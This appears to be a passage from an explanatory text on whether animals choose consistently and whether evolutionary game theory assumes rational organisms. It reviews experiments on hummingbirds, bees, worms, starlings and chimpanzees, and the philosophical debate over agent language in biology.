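Models of learning and imitation make weaker rationality assumptions than classical game theory, because individuals respond to success without analysing the game. Models of inherited acts and rules assume no rationality, even when the rule is as elaborate as tit for tat. Models of inherited preferences do not always assume less rationality than classical game theory. The fitness-maximiser at the lake, for example, must know what the spiteful fisher wants and work out how hard they will fish, just as the guilty player in the Prisoner's Dilemma had to work out that her opponent would defect.

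## Do real animals choose consistently, and does the theory need them to?

Animals would choose consistently if they always performed the best act, as the behavioural gambit assumes, and did so by ranking their options on one scale of value. Claim (c) is that real animals do choose consistently. This claim is only about the pattern of their choices (E-rationality), so experimenters can test it by offering animals options and recording which they take.

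### Three tests of consistency

Suppose that a hummingbird can choose among three kinds of flower.

| Flower | Nectar | Sugar in the nectar | Time to reach the nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 30 microlitres | 20% | 3 seconds |
| **B** | 20 microlitres | 10% | 1 second |
| **C** | 10 microlitres | 30% | 2 seconds |

A bird's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The flowers hold 6, 2 and 3 units of sugar, and a bird that always chose the flower with more total sugar would meet this requirement.

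Another bird might take whichever flower is better on more of the three features. It would choose A over B, because A has more and sweeter nectar. It would choose B over C, because B has more nectar and is quicker. But it would choose C over A, because C has sweeter nectar and is quicker. No set of values could produce these choices, since A would need a higher value than B, B a higher value than C, and C a higher value than A.

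Economists also test how an animal's choices change when it gets an extra option. Suppose a bird makes 60 per cent of its visits to A and 40 per cent to B, and a new option, C, then takes 10 per cent of visits. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding an inferior option leave the preference between the others unchanged. In its strict form, the ratio of visits to A and B must stay at 60 to 40, so their shares should fall to 54 and 36 per cent. Regularity is a weaker condition, which requires only that neither share rise. If A stays at 60 per cent and B falls to 30, the bird breaks the strict rule but not regularity. If B rises to 45 per cent, the bird breaks both.

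### Hummingbirds, bees and worms

Bateson (2010), in *Rational Choice Behavior*, describes an experiment in which she and two colleagues offered rufous hummingbirds two kinds of artificial flower. One held 20 microlitres of 40 per cent sugar solution and the other held 40 microlitres of 20 per cent solution, so they contained about the same amount of sugar. The researchers then added a third kind. When it held 10 microlitres at 30 per cent, which is worse than the concentrated flower in both volume and concentration, the birds made a larger share of their visits to the concentrated flower. When it held 30 microlitres at 10 per cent, which is worse than the large flower in both respects, their preference shifted towards the large flower. The birds therefore violated both independence and regularity.

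Bateson suggests that they ranked the flowers separately on volume and concentration. With two flowers, each ranks first on one feature and second on the other, so the flowers tie. When the small 30 per cent flower is added, the concentrated flower ranks first and second, while the large flower ranks first and third. The concentrated flower now looks better, although neither it nor the large flower has changed.

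Hurly and Oseen had reported another inconsistency in the same species in 1999. In pairs, the birds preferred flowers with a constant amount of nectar to flowers with a variable amount, but among three kinds they preferred the one with intermediate variability. Sharoni Shafir had earlier tested honeybees with artificial flowers that differed in depth and nectar volume. Some bees preferred A to B, B to C and C to D, but preferred D to A.

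The most detailed evidence comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode worm with 302 nerve cells. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, put 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish with a different option on each side, and counted how many went each way. They tested all 378 pairings of 28 options, which were a blank and various doses of seven attractive chemicals. In more than 85 per cent of the pairings, the worms preferred the option that attracted them more when each was offered alone.

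Some combinations did not fit this ranking. At certain doses, worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. When the researchers offered isoamyl alcohol and diacetyl with a blank as the third option, about twice as many worms chose isoamyl alcohol as diacetyl. When the researchers replaced the blank with trimethylthiazole, about twice as many chose diacetyl as isoamyl alcohol, although only a tenth went to trimethylthiazole. The share choosing diacetyl rose above a half, which violates regularity.

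A group can have circular preferences even if each member is consistent, just as three voters with different rankings can produce a circular majority. To check for this, the researchers retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most chose diacetyl the second time, so the worms did not seem to have fixed individual tastes.

Iwanir and colleagues traced the effect to the AWA cells, a pair of sensory cells that respond to both odours. Diacetyl in the background weakened the cells' response to trimethylthiazole, and at moderate doses it made that odour repel the worms instead of attracting them. Trimethylthiazole in the background had no such effect on the worms' attraction to diacetyl. Mutants without the receptor that detects diacetyl stayed attracted to trimethylthiazole with or without diacetyl in the background.

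Such circles were rare, making up only 3 per cent of the 243 sets of three different chemicals that the researchers could classify with statistical confidence. They note that their doses may differ from those that worms meet in nature.

Even organisms without nerve cells can choose inconsistently. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* lists amoebas among the organisms that do, along with starlings, hummingbirds and honeybees. In 2011, Latty and Beekman published a test of a slime mould, which also has no nerve cells.

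### Animals that pass

Other experiments have found consistent choices. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, offered male flies a choice between two females from different inbred lines, testing all 45 pairings of ten lines. Only 5 per cent of the possible sets of three lines produced circular choices. Random mating would have produced them in a quarter of the sets, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons form a circle. A repeat of the experiment gave the same figure, and males from an unrelated strain were slightly more consistent. Males tested in the dark produced no circles.

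This is good evidence of a ranking across the population, but weaker evidence about individuals, because each male chose only once. The ranking partly reflected the females' behaviour, since males mated more often with females that accepted them quickly. Arbuthnott and colleagues also wanted to show that males chose the females that produced the most offspring. They found this link only after leaving out one line, whose females were very fertile but unpopular.

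Starlings have passed some tests of consistent choice and failed others. In *Starlings uphold principles of economic rationality for delay and probability of reward*, Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2013) found no violations of transitivity or independence when the options differed in how soon or how likely food was to arrive. Hummingbirds and honeybees had failed earlier tests in which the options differed in two features at once. According to Bateson, people also tend to choose inconsistently in such cases.

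In another experiment, starlings could either walk or fly to get food. According to the summary in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó, 2023), they walked when the food was very close and flew otherwise, which gave them the greatest net gain of energy. The experimenters compared the birds' choices with a calculated best choice, which is a stricter test than consistency.

### Did the animal change between tests?

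A woman can prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later without being irrational, because she is no longer hungry. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, use this example to explain a problem with animal experiments. Experimenters can tell people what the options are, but animals have to learn by trying them, and trying different options can leave animals in different states.

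The researchers gave starlings a choice between more food after a longer wait and less food after a shorter one, with the same ratio of food to waiting time for both. They then added one of two inferior options, or decoys. One decoy gave a lot of food slowly and the other gave a little food quickly, so birds trained with the first decoy ate more during the experiment.

The researchers did not correct for this difference in six starlings. These birds tended to prefer the larger, later reward more strongly with the decoy that gave less food, and some comparisons between the two treatments looked like violations of regularity and independence. Six other starlings received extra food to make up the difference, and their choices showed no violations. In a separate experiment, the researchers produced the same shift in preference with extra food and no decoys. They suggest that a well-fed bird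 chooses less strictly because a mistake does it less harm.

The groups were small, and one of the main differences was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the experiment could have missed a weak effect of the decoys themselves. But it shows that hunger alone can produce a pattern that others had interpreted as irrational.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues think the same problem may affect earlier studies. In one, grey jays chose between a small, safe reward and a larger one deeper inside a tube, where the risk seemed greater. Jays that had collected about 25 raisins in training took the risk more often than jays that had collected about 62. The original researchers attributed this to a bias in how the jays compared options, but the jays that had collected fewer raisins may have needed food more.

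Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that differences in state explain every violation. Such differences are unlikely to explain the worms' choices, because every worm had gone without food for about an hour and then chose only once.

### When selection favours inconsistent choices

Even an animal in a constant state may do best by choosing inconsistently. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) showed that an animal maximising its rate of food gain can violate both transitivity and independence, because an option that is present now may soon disappear or a better one may return.

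Handling time can also change which food an animal should choose. Suppose a bird has four minutes to feed. A large fruit gives 8 units of energy and takes four minutes to eat, while a medium fruit gives 5 units and takes two minutes. The bird should eat the large one. If there is also a small fruit that gives 4 units and takes two minutes, the bird should start with the medium fruit, because it can then eat both and get 9 units. The small fruit is worse than the medium one, yet adding it makes the medium fruit the best first choice. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* makes the same point with the example of a property developer who renovates one house at a time.

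The time between trials may also explain some puzzling choices by monkeys. D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, offered twelve capuchins a choice between a piece of a favourite food and the same piece plus a less preferred one. More food should be better, and as a group the monkeys preferred the pair. But when the extra food was one they had rarely chosen before, eight of the twelve showed no clear preference with 10 seconds between trials, and five showed none with 30 seconds. When the extra food was nearly as good as the favourite, only one monkey was indifferent with the shorter wait and none with the longer one.

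The researchers suggest that eating the poor food delays the next chance to get the good one, so the poor food is worth less when trials are close together. The experiment tests whether animals always take the more abundant option, not whether their choices satisfy transitivity or independence. The food items weighed between 0.01 and 0.3 grams, so a monkey lost very little by being indifferent.

Circular preferences can also be adaptive. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, describes a 2007 model by Houston and colleagues in which an animal tries to survive the winter. Its feeding options offer equally nutritious food but differ in the risk of predators and the chance of finding food. The best strategy includes circular choices when the animal is neither well fed nor starving.

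An example with exaggerated risks shows how this can happen. A bird needs one more meal in the next two days and visits one feeding place each day.

| Feeding place | Chance of surviving the day | Chance that a survivor finds a meal |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedge** | 100% | 20% |
| **Field edge** | 75% | 50% |
| **Open field** | 70% | 80% |

Suppose that only two of the places are open, the same two on both days. Once the bird has eaten, it should go to the safer place. If it is still hungry on the second day, it should go where it has the best chance of both surviving and eating, which is always the riskier place.

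If the hedge and the open field are available, a bird that starts in the hedge finds a meal 20 per cent of the time and is then safe. Otherwise, it must try the open field the next day, where it has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent chance of success. Its overall chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.56 = 64.8 per cent. The other figures are calculated in the same way.

| Places open on both days | Chance of success if it starts in the safer place | Chance of success if it starts in the riskier place | Best start |
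|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedge and field edge** | 50.0% | 51.6% | Field edge |
| **Field edge and open field** | 49.1% | 49.8% | Open field |
| **Hedge and open field** | 64.8% | 63.8% | Hedge |

The bird should prefer the field edge to the hedge, the open field to the field edge, and the hedge to the open field. Starting in the hedge is worth more when the open field is the alternative, because the bird can fall back on the open field the next day. Today's places therefore help predict tomorrow's, a possibility Houston pointed out in 1997. If tomorrow's places did not depend on today's, each place would have a single value and this circle of preferences would disappear. It would also disappear if the bird needed no meals, because it should then always choose the safer place, or if it needed two, because it should then always choose the riskier one.

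The money pump is a well-known argument against circular preferences. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would pay a little for each swap, so a merchant could keep trading with them until they had nothing left. This would not work on the bird, because a merchant who offered swaps among all three places would make all three available. The best start would then be the hedge, with 64.8 per cent against 63.8 for the open field and 58.5 for the field edge, so the bird would go there and stop trading.

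### Must an animal that maximises fitness be consistent?

Kacelnik argued that any B-rational animal should also be E-rational, because an animal that consistently maximises its inclusive fitness is maximising a single quantity.

The bird in the example maximises its chance of survival, yet its choices between feeding places form a circle. Kacelnik's conclusion is true of the bird's complete plans. "Start in the hedge, and go to the open field if still hungry" gives a 64.8 per cent chance of survival wherever the bird can follow it, and the bird always takes the best plan available. But experimenters usually test choices between single items, such as flowers or feeding places. Kacelnik's argument applies to these only if each item adds the same amount to fitness whatever else is on offer and whatever state the animal is in. In the wild this is often untrue, because food is worth more to a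 hungry animal and today's choice affects what it can do tomorrow. Veit, following Okasha, concludes that the strategy should be judged rather than the single choice.

A different premise can fail in the laboratory, where conditions may differ from those in which the behaviour evolved. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave starlings a choice between two options, each followed by a ten-second wait. One produced food 20 per cent of the time, and a signal at the start of the wait showed whether food was coming. The other produced food 50 per cent of the time, but its signals carried no information. The birds chose the first option 99.9 per cent of the time and so lost 60 per cent of the food they could have had. They still chose it when the researchers cut its chance of food to 10 per cent.

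The information was useless in the experiment because the birds had to wait ten seconds anyway, but in the wild a predator can give up when it sees that its prey will escape. A starling that could leave on bad news would wait two seconds on average for a 20 per cent chance of food, which is 0.1 rewards per second. The other option would give 0.5 rewards for a ten-second wait, which is 0.05 per second.

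This explanation also assumes that starlings ignore the time they spend searching between hunts when they compare two options. If each search took more than about three seconds, a predator that counted search time would do better with the 50 per cent option, even if it could abandon hopeless hunts. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore explain the birds' choice by a rule that works well in many natural conditions, rather than by a calculation that is correct in all of them.

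### Do some animals reason?

Whether an animal's choices are consistent does not show whether it reasons. To find out whether any animals are PP-rational, researchers have to study how the animals reach their choices.

One method tests whether animals can work out an order. The experimenter trains an animal on the pairs A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and E, always rewarding the choice of the earlier letter. The animal then chooses between B and D, which it has never seen together. Each was the rewarded choice in one of its two training pairs, so remembering rewards alone should not favour either. Most animals choose B, as they would if they had inferred the order. But B had also appeared with A, which was always rewarded, and D with E, which never was, so some of the value of A and E may have transferred to B and D. Bateson concluded in 2010 that there was little evidence of reasoning in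 animals that a simpler process could not explain.

Melis and Monsó distinguish two ways of responding to evidence. A gazelle that believes a waterhole is safe but runs away when it hears a rustle responds to evidence without having to think about it as evidence, and they think many animals do this. Reflective reasoning also requires an animal to assess the evidence itself, for example by recognising that a source is unreliable. Philosophers call such information an undermining defeater, because it removes a reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

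Some older experiments suggest that animals can respond to evidence that a source is unreliable. Researchers repeatedly played vervet monkeys a recording of a group member's call for a rival group when no rival was there. The listeners came to ignore the call, and they also paid less attention to the same monkey's other call with a similar meaning. They may have judged the caller unreliable. Melis and Monsó noted in 2023 that nobody had yet published a direct test.

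Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) have since provided one in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*. Chimpanzees formed a belief about where a reward was and then received evidence for another location. They kept their first belief when the new evidence was weaker and changed it when it was stronger. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes a test in which new information undermined the earlier evidence. The chimpanzees heard something bouncing around inside a box and took it for food. When the experimenter pulled out a stone, they switched to the other box. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees explicitly weigh pieces of evidence against each other.

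If they are right, at least one species besides our own is PP-rational in some of its decisions. In a model of a contest between chimpanzees, reasoning would be part of how the animals carry out their strategies, just as a light receptor is part of how a cinquefoil carries out its strategy.

### What would a violation refute?

Suppose hummingbirds inherit one of two ways of choosing flowers. Careful birds compare total sugar and get 10 units from each flower, which takes them 5 seconds including the choice. Birds that count ranks sometimes pick a poorer flower, so they average 9 units but take only 4 seconds. The careful type gets 2 units a second and the rank-counting type 2.25. If more energy means more offspring, the rank-counting type spreads, even though it may prefer flower A to B, B to C, and C to A.

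A biologist who had left out the time needed to choose would have predicted that the birds choose carefully, and their circular preferences would show that the model had the wrong payoffs. In other cases, the model may have the wrong list of available strategies. Worms that lack the diacetyl receptor keep their preference for trimethylthiazole when diacetyl is present, but they also can no longer detect diacetyl with that pair of cells. There may be no mutation that removes the interference without harming the worm in some other way.

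It is also possible that inconsistent animals, even in their natural surroundings, leave fewer offspring than a consistent type that could arise by mutation. If the inconsistent animals remained the common type for many generations, that would be evidence against the claim that their behaviour is optimal. The claim is hard to test because a biologist can nearly always suggest another fitness cost or difference in state. Bateson writes that behavioural ecologists assume that animals ultimately maximise fitness and generally do not test this assumption. An explanation of an apparent violation is more convincing when it makes a new prediction. Schuck-Paim and colleagues' explanation, for example, predicted that extra food would remove the effect of the decoys.

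None of these results would refute the selection mechanism, because experiments on preferences between flowers or odours do not measure how the shares of inherited types in a population change. To refute it, an experimenter would have to show that inherited types differ in reproductive success but that their shares do not change as the difference predicts, after allowing for chance and for the way the trait is inherited.

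Circular preferences would matter more for Alger's models, because the people in them inherit preferences and then maximise according to them. If a species' preferences were circular, its members would have nothing to maximise, and an economist could not derive their equilibrium that way.

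## Why do biologists speak as if organisms chose, and does it mislead?

Biologists can explain why trees stop at a certain height, or why a hummingbird's way of choosing flowers spreads, without assuming that any organism reasons. But they usually call the result a tree's strategy, a bird's decision or an ant's best response. Readers who take these words in their everyday sense conclude that the theory presupposes rational organisms. Physicists and chemists do not write this way. According to IAI's *Looking at genes through a human lens*, an essay by a biologist, biologists justify talk of purposes and strategies by pointing to Darwin, who showed how a mechanical process of inheritance and reproduction can produce the appearance of design.

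### Three sentences translated

If this language is shorthand, a biologist should be able to replace it with statements about inherited types and how common they are. The cactus below comes from Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, and the rat and the bee come from Okasha (2022), *Goal Attributions in Biology*.

| Shorthand | Translation |
|---|---|
| Growing spines is the cactus's strategy against grazing animals. | Cacti with spines lost less tissue to grazing animals than cacti without them and left more offspring, which inherited the spines. Spiny cacti therefore became more common. |
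| A female rat decides to kill her malformed young because she knows they will not survive and does not want to waste milk on them. | Females that inherited a tendency to kill pups with certain signs of malformation raised more young than females that fed every pup. The tendency therefore became more common. |
| A worker honeybee's best response to another worker's egg is to eat it, because she wants the queen's sons reared instead. | Genes that made workers eat each other's eggs left more copies than genes that did not, because the queen's sons were more likely to carry them than the sons of other workers. |

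The sentence about the cactus keeps almost all its meaning in the longer version, which also shows what would make the claim false. If spines had spread only because they shade the stem, they would not be a strategy against grazing animals.

To see how the rat's behaviour could spread, suppose a female has eight pups, two of them malformed and certain to die. If she feeds them all, each healthy pup has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, so she raises 3.6 on average. If she kills the malformed two, the others get more milk, their chances rise to 75 per cent, and she raises 4.5. If 10 per cent of females have this tendency and daughters behave as their mothers did, 12.2 per cent of the next generation will have it. This explanation leaves out what the rat knows. A mother that responds to smell would kill a healthy pup that happened to smell wrong, while a mother that knew which pups would die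 would spare it. The calculation works for either mother as long as such mistakes are rare.

Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so workers can have sons without mating. Suppose that the queen mated with ten males, each of which fathered a tenth of the workers, and that one worker carries a rare gene. If she got it from the queen, half of the queen's sons have it too. If she got it from her father, none of them do. A son of the queen therefore has a 25 per cent chance of carrying the gene. The chance is 15 per cent for another worker's son, because most workers have different fathers. If the queen had mated only once, the chance for a worker's son would be 37.5 per cent, and relatedness alone would not favour eating workers' eggs. Here the genetic account explains more than the shorthand, which gives no reason why a bee should want the queen's sons reared.

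### Two kinds of explanation

Biologists distinguish between explaining why selection favoured a behaviour (an ultimate explanation) and describing the process in the animal that produces it (a proximate explanation). Saying of a bee that "she wants the queen's sons reared" is acceptable shorthand for an ultimate explanation. Okasha thinks it is wrong as a proximate explanation, because a bee's nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid for it to want this. The wording is the same in both cases, so a reader can easily mistake one for the other.

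Even experts can be unsure which proximate explanation is right. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, often losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to study the terrain before they set out. Okasha reports experiments in which the spiders followed a simple rule, choosing a direction at each moment according to whether they could see horizontal lines. Explaining the detours by a plan would have been wrong about the spider's mind, but the ultimate explanation, that spiders which took such detours caught more prey, would not have changed.

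### Why people see minds where there are none

Heavy stones in Death Valley leave long, nearly straight tracks across a dry lake bed, as if they were travelling to a chosen place. Light winds push them along while thin sheets of ice melt beneath them. Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, uses the stones to illustrate anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human minds or bodies in things that lack them.

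People respond similarly to much simpler things. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, adults watched a short film in which two triangles and a circle moved in and out of a larger square. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, cites the finding that viewers described the shapes as having intentions and goals. He also describes talks by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whose audiences cannot help sensing that his orangutan puppet is aware of them, although they know it is not.

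Varella thinks this tendency evolved because failing to notice a real agent, such as a predator, was often more dangerous than imagining one in the sound of the wind. If he is right, it is not surprising that people think of a plan when they hear of a cactus's strategy.

This does not show that the sentence about the cactus is wrong, since the same tendency leads people to see intentions in each other, and there they are usually right. It does weaken the argument that agent language is justified because an organism's behaviour suddenly makes sense once we know what it is trying to do, since people have the same feeling about triangles. A better test is whether a lineage became common by behaving that way. Stones do not reproduce, so no lineage of stones became common by travelling in straight lines, and "the stone is heading for the far shore" has no translation like the one for the cactus.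 Varella himself thinks that biologists cannot do without anthropomorphic thinking and should not try to, because it also suggests questions about what traits are for and makes explanations shorter.

### What makes an organism like an agent

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith named this way of thinking "agential" in 2009. Veit defines agential thinking as modelling an entity or process "as making a choice in order to achieve a goal". In his book, Okasha divides it into two types, depending on whether the supposed agent is a product of selection, such as a cactus, or selection itself.

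Darwin treated selection as an agent when he wrote that it was "daily and hourly scrutinising" the world for useful variations. In an interview for the Big Biology podcast episode *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Okasha said that treating selection as an agent generally misleads. It suggests that selection has foresight, or that it steadily improves a population. Steady improvement occurs only in the simplest models and not, for example, in the Hawk-Dove game.

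Okasha argues that treating an organism as an agent is often justified because it attributes a goal to the whole organism, whereas functions belong to individual traits. A biologist who says that a cactus's spines function to keep grazers away is describing only the spines. One who says that the cactus is protecting itself implies that its spines, roots and flowers all contribute to a single end, the cactus's fitness. Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose. He compares an organism that lacks it to a person whose aims conflict so badly that nobody can say what he or she wants. Grafen's picture of an organism as a maximising agent relies on the same condition.

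Flowering plants sometimes don't meet it. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have a few genes of their own, and in most plants seeds inherit these only from the plant that bears them. Some of these genes stop a plant from making pollen, a condition biologists call male sterility. Suppose that a normal plant bears 10 seeds and fathers 10 on other plants, while a male-sterile plant uses the resources it saves to bear 2 more seeds.

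| | Seeds borne | Seeds fathered | Seeds that get its mitochondrial genes | Seeds that get half its other genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal plant** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Male-sterile plant** | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The mitochondrial gene that causes male sterility spreads while male-sterile plants are rare, because it reaches 12 seeds instead of 10. A gene in the cell nucleus that restored the pollen would also spread, because it would reach half of 20 seeds instead of half of 12. Some male-sterile plants still grow stamens, the organs that normally make pollen. In the interview, Okasha asked whether such a plant is trying to fertilise itself. He thought its stamens suggest that it is, but its lack of pollen suggests that it isn't. A biologist can work out what each gene gains without answering that question.

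Parasites can similarly make part of an organism's behaviour serve them instead of the organism. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there with its jaws, which makes a grazing sheep more likely to swallow it. The fluke can complete its life cycle only in the sheep. A biologist who asked how climbing helps the ant would be looking for an advantage that does not exist. The rest of the ant's behaviour, such as its search for food, still serves the ant.

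Okasha thinks that such conflicts are usually limited because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them. For example, one process normally gives each chromosome in a pair an equal chance of reaching an egg or sperm. Agent language works as well as it does because this suppression is effective.

### Does one goal have to be enough?

Wilson objects that the condition is either too strict or too weak. If every trait must have evolved for the organism's fitness, hardly any organism qualifies as an agent, since biologists find genes in conflict almost wherever they look. If some disunity is allowed, a biologist can still treat the male-sterile plant as an agent, one that might "tolerate" what its mitochondrial genes do. People have conflicting aims too, and we still call them agents.

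Wilson also describes how fire ant workers with one version of a gene behead queens that lack it, probably recognising them by smell. A biologist could say that the gene aims to eliminate its rival. But whole ants do the killing, and Wilson sees no reason why a biologist could not describe it as the ants' own goal.

Okasha agrees that unity comes in degrees, so a biologist cannot use it to decide exactly when to stop speaking of the organism and start speaking of its genes. But Wilson's way of keeping the plant as an agent, which is to say that it tolerates its sterility, does not predict when sterility will spread, or that a gene restoring pollen will spread after it. Comparing 12 seeds with 10, and 20 with 12, predicts both.

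### A useful stance or a trap?

Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who has most strongly defended agent language, calls the method behind it the intentional stance. In the instructions Veit quotes, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants in the light of those beliefs. For example, we can suppose that a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 18 wants 20 and believes that the room is colder, and predict that it will turn on the heating. Dennett thinks that a thermostat's preferences differ from a person's only in complexity, and that the question of which preferences are real has no sharp answer.

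Dennett's intentional stance correctly predicts that the smaller of two stags will retreat, if we suppose that the smaller stag wants to avoid injury and can see that it will lose. For plants that all face the same good and bad years, the stance works only if we first calculate what selection favours and then attribute a matching desire to the plants.

Godfrey-Smith accepts that agent language has "real heuristic power" in some contexts, meaning that it helps people find hypotheses, but he considers it a trap. He argues that once biologists begin to think of little agents with agendas, they find it hard to stop and become unwilling to accept explanations without one. He borrows the term "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of seeing reasons and plots behind every evolutionary outcome.

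Dennett replied that he had expected many bad examples in Godfrey-Smith's book and found none, but the book does contain one specific argument. An agent that pursues a goal over thousands of generations has to last that long, at least in the form of copies. Biologists who describe evolution as such a pursuit may therefore conclude, as Richard Dawkins did in *The Selfish Gene*, that selection requires long-lasting things that copy themselves, namely genes. Godfrey-Smith thinks this requirement comes from the metaphor. Selection needs only new individuals that resemble their parents. For example, tall people tend to have tall children, although no child is a copy of a parent.

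Veit tries to supply the missing examples of this language misleading biologists. In still broth, some mutants of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* make a glue that holds cells together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Biologists call cells that live in the mat without using resources to make glue "cheats". These cells multiply until the mat falls apart. In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that they could also be the mat's offspring, since they can leave it and start new mats elsewhere. In an experiment published in 2014, groups whose life cycle included the cheats became fitter than groups from which the researchers removed them.

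Veit thinks the word "cheat" made this idea harder to see, because people assume that cheating is a problem to solve. He cites the biologist Corina Tarnita, who recommends calling the two types "producers" and "non-producers". The example supports her recommendation better than it supports a case against agential thinking. But Rainey and Kerr used "cheats" in the title of the paper that proposed the idea, so the word did not stop them from thinking of it. Veit also has no comparison with biologists who used neutral terms. He concedes that agential language does not block new hypotheses entirely, and he leaves open whether the mistake was to think of the cells as agents or only to think of them as cheats.

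The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner considers this kind of scrutiny beside the point. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), he points out that all models contain features the world lacks, such as the fractions of a rabbit that biologists allow when they model rabbit populations. In his view, a concept belongs in science if it leads to testable predictions. He argues that saying a trait has a best value requires having in mind an agent and a goal for which it is best, but does not imply that the trait has reached that value.

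Gardner also says that people stumped by a logical problem can often solve it at once when someone restates it in terms of agents with goals. The tendency that misleads people about sliding stones may therefore help them find hypotheses about animals. But he offers no comparison either. As Okasha replied, the fact that many biologists think this way does not show that it helps them.

Gardner and Okasha also disagree about whether theory can identify the agent. Gardner reads Fisher's 1930 theorem about selection and fitness as proof that the individual organism is the agent and that its goal is to maximise its fitness. According to Veit's *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021), Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher.

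### Could the words be literally true?

Dennett, Gardner and Okasha can all defend agent language without claiming that a cactus has a mind like ours. The philosopher Carrie Figdor goes further in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). Wilson summarises her position, which she calls literalism, as the view that whole organisms, and even nerve cells, literally have the psychological states that scientists ascribe to them. On this view, a biologist who writes that a fly prefers one smell to another is speaking literally.

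Some words are more plausibly taken literally than others. In the interview with Big Biology, Okasha was willing to say that all organisms, including microbes, make decisions, because they gather information and respond to it in different ways. That is close to what defenders of plant decision-making claim. But he denied that most organisms have a mental representation of a goal, which he thinks an organism needs in order to literally want something.

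Some biologists and philosophers also claim that all organisms really are agents and that selection and development cannot explain their agency. *Biological agency* rejects this claim as theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. Evolutionary game theory does not depend on the outcome of this dispute.

### What the sentence about the bee commits a modeller to

The positions differ in what they require before a biologist may say that a worker bee wants the queen's sons reared.

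| Position | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| **Dennett** | Treating the bee as if it wanted this predicts what it does. |
| **Gardner** | The assumption leads to testable predictions, for example that workers eat fewer of each other's eggs in species whose queens mate only once. |
| **Okasha** | The bee's traits evolved mainly because they served one goal, its inclusive fitness. |
| **Godfrey-Smith and Veit** | A biologist can restate the sentence in terms of inherited types, and the restatement does the explaining. |
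| **Figdor** | The bee literally wants something. |

Only a literal reading of the bee's "wants" commits the modeller to a claim about its mind. Even a modeller who reads them literally can derive the egg-eating by comparing 25 per cent with 15 per cent, without mentioning wants. And even if the bee literally had wants, that would not make it rational in the sense that requires reasoning from reasons.

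Okasha's condition has practical consequences for modellers. A modeller who treats whole plants as the players, and the seeds they bear and father as the payoffs, assumes that a gene gains whatever its plant gains. This is false for male sterility, so the model would predict that the trait disappears, although it actually spreads. Counting only the seeds that inherit the gene corrects the error.
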